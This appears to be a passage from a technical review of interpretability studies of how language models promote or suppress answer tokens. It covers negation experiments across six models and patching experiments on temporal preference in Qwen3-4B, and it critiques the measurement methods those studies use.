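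Feed-forward layers contribute to this suppression indirectly, so a table of direct effects would show only attention's contribution. In two fully trained GPT-2 models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first feed-forward layer's output with its output on a matching sentence without the repetition. This reduced the lead of "Mary" by 4.1 in one model and 4.6 in the other. Replacing the suppressing heads reduced it by only 1.9 and 1.5 respectively. Later heads apparently rely on the first feed-forward layer to recognise the repeated name.

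### Negation

A model can avoid repeating "John" or "Beijing" by looking up the token in the text. Negation is harder because the words to avoid are usually absent from it. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model has to work out that "frog" is wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) with 648 prompts, made from 162 questions in four templates. They paired each prompt with an affirmative version and gave each version one right answer.

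Adding the separate effects of "not" and "amphibian" can't produce the right answer. Suppose "amphibian" puts "frog" 3 logits ahead of "dog". To reverse this in "not an amphibian", "not" would have to favour "dog" over "frog" by more than 3. But "mammal" puts "dog" ahead, so in "not a mammal", "not" would have to favour "frog". One fixed effect can't do both, whatever the rest of the sentence contributes. The final logits are still a sum of the layers' outputs, but some component must first combine "not" with the word it negates.

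Zhou and colleagues compare two ways a model could name an animal that is not an amphibian. In suppression, it would raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians. In construction, it would build a representation of "not an amphibian" and promote animals that fit it, such as "dog". Construction corresponds to promotion in the 2022 sense, and suppression to elimination.

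Most of the six models they tested performed near chance on the negated prompts:

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Negated, without late attention | Negated, without any late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
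| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 61.6% |

Accuracy here means that the right answer had a higher logit than the wrong one. In at least 95% of pairs, adding "not" raised the logit of the answer that fits the negated prompt relative to the other answer's, but often not by enough to reverse their order.

For the column "without late attention", Zhou and colleagues let each position attend only to itself and the first token from a certain layer onwards. This improved accuracy in every model, so late attention had been promoting words such as "frog" that are merely associated with "amphibian". The column "without any late layers" uses the logit lens, which also skips the later feed-forward layers. The lens improved accuracy by less in all six models, which suggests that the late feed-forward layers help the right answer, although the lens may also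 decode intermediate layers poorly. Both columns use the best layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts, so they probably overstate the gains.

To find out how the models compute the negated meaning, the researchers examined Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more closely. By layer 4, a linear classifier applied to the residual stream at "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. Around layer 14 of Llama, attention carries information about the whole phrase to the last position, and disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

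Zhou and colleagues projected the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and had another language model label the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer had a high-scoring token that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In more than 30%, at least one layer had a low-scoring token related to the concept being negated, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both kinds of token were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct the negated meaning and suppress the original concept, with construction playing the larger part.

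The researchers used a sparse autoencoder on the late feed-forward layers, which approximates a layer's output as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors called latents. For each of roughly 20 examples, they examined the 50 or so latents that contributed most to the right answer's advantage. Only 13 latents, from 8 of the examples, were interpretable and promoted a fitting concept. For example, on a prompt about operating systems that aren't open source, a latent in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". In the other examples, the latents were uninterpretable or the autoencoder's approximation error accounted for the whole effect. These cases show that feed-forward layers can promote a constructed concept, but they are too few to show that the layers usually handle negation this way.

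### Whether suppressed tokens are harder to read

The labelling method may explain part of the gap between 80% and 30%. Most of the world's place names fit "not in Asia", so a relevant token is far more likely to appear by chance than for "in Asia". The instructions to the labelling model were also generous. In their worked example, "remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could describe something that doesn't decompose. With nine layers and ten tokens per layer, each example had 90 chances to match. Labelling the tokens from the affirmative prompts in the same way would show how many matches occur without negation.

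A list of the ten lowest-scoring tokens can also miss suppression. If attention lowers the score of "frog" by 2 but lowers a few dozen rare word fragments by 3, "frog" won't appear in the list, although it is the only one with any chance of coming next. Attention may also add 1 to "frog" in the negated prompt and 3 in the affirmative one. The smaller increase could change the answer, but "frog" wouldn't have a low score in either prompt.

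Zhou and colleagues found that the tokens their 13 latents demoted were mostly uninterpretable. This is some evidence that those latents don't suppress a particular concept, but the researchers were looking for latents that promote one. The lowest-ranked tokens in a projection can be interpretable, as they are for OPT's token detectors and the neurons that suppress years.

A better comparison would use the known answers instead of the extremes of the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues already score components by how much they favour the right answer over the wrong one. Measuring each answer separately against the vocabulary average, in both the affirmative and the negated prompt, would show which answer's score changed without requiring anyone to interpret a list of tokens.

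### Choosing between two words

Log-probabilities seem to offer a simpler way to separate promotion from suppression, because a researcher can report the changes for the right and wrong words separately. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They asked the model to classify paired goals, such as cooking a family dinner and becoming a top chef, as short-term or long-term, and kept the 160 pairs it classified correctly.

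They then ran the model on one prompt of a pair and replaced its residual stream at the last position with the one from the other prompt. When they did this at successive layers, most of the switch in the answer appeared between layers 20 and 27. The right word's log-probability rose at nearly the same rate in both directions, but the wrong word's fell at different rates. At layer 24, copying from the short-term prompt produced 47% of the full drop in "long", while copying from the long-term prompt produced 23% of the full drop in "short". Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the model promotes the two answers about equally well but needs additional late computation to push "short" down.

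Changes in log-probability aren't enough to tell whether a component promotes the right word or suppresses the wrong one. Suppose two words share all the probability, and a patch moves the right word from 0.1 to 0.5 and the wrong word from 0.9 to 0.5. Their log-probabilities change by +1.61 and −0.59, which looks like promotion with a little suppression. If the patch instead moves the right word from 0.5 to 0.9 and the wrong word from 0.5 to 0.1, the changes are +0.59 and −1.61, which looks mostly like suppression. Yet the logit difference changes by the same 2.2 in both cases, and either case could result from raising the right word's logit, lowering the wrong word's, or both.

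The same effect makes suppression appear to lag behind promotion across layers. Suppose the right word's lead rises steadily from −4 to 4:

| Lead of the right word | Progress of the lead | Progress of the right word's log-probability | Progress of the wrong word's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −2 | 25% | 47% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 75% | 97% | 53% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

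A general bias towards "short" could also produce the difference between the two directions. Qwen3-4B seems to have such a bias, since it answered "short" in all 15 of its mistakes on clear examples. Suppose "short" leads by 6 when it is right and "long" leads by 4 when it is right. Copying from a short-term prompt then moves the lead of "short" from −4 to 6. At 60% of the way, the lead is 2, and "long" has completed 35% of its drop while "short" has completed 97% of its gain. Copying in the other direction moves the lead of "long" from −6 to 4. At 60% of the way, the lead is 0, and "short" has completed only 17% of its drop while "long" has completed 89% of its gain.

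This imaginary model has no separate mechanism for suppression, yet it shows a twofold gap in suppression and a small gap in promotion, much like the measured results. Whether the bias explains the whole gap in Qwen3-4B depends on the actual probabilities before and after patching, and on how much probability goes to other tokens.

The experiment also doesn't separate attention from feed-forward layers, because the residual stream contains the earlier outputs of both. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the outputs of individual layers on the same task, feed-forward layers 8 to 11, 18 and 27 stood out, and layer 24 had the strongest attention effect. But when the model chose between a smaller early payment and a larger late one, feed-forward layers 31 and 35 mattered most. Layers 8 to 11 probably act mainly through later layers, so their effects don't show which word they directly favour.

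If any of these feed-forward layers changed the right word's log-probability more than the wrong word's, that would be poor evidence of promotion, because the starting probabilities alone can produce such a difference. Tracking the logits of "short" and "long" separately, each relative to the vocabulary average, would avoid this problem.
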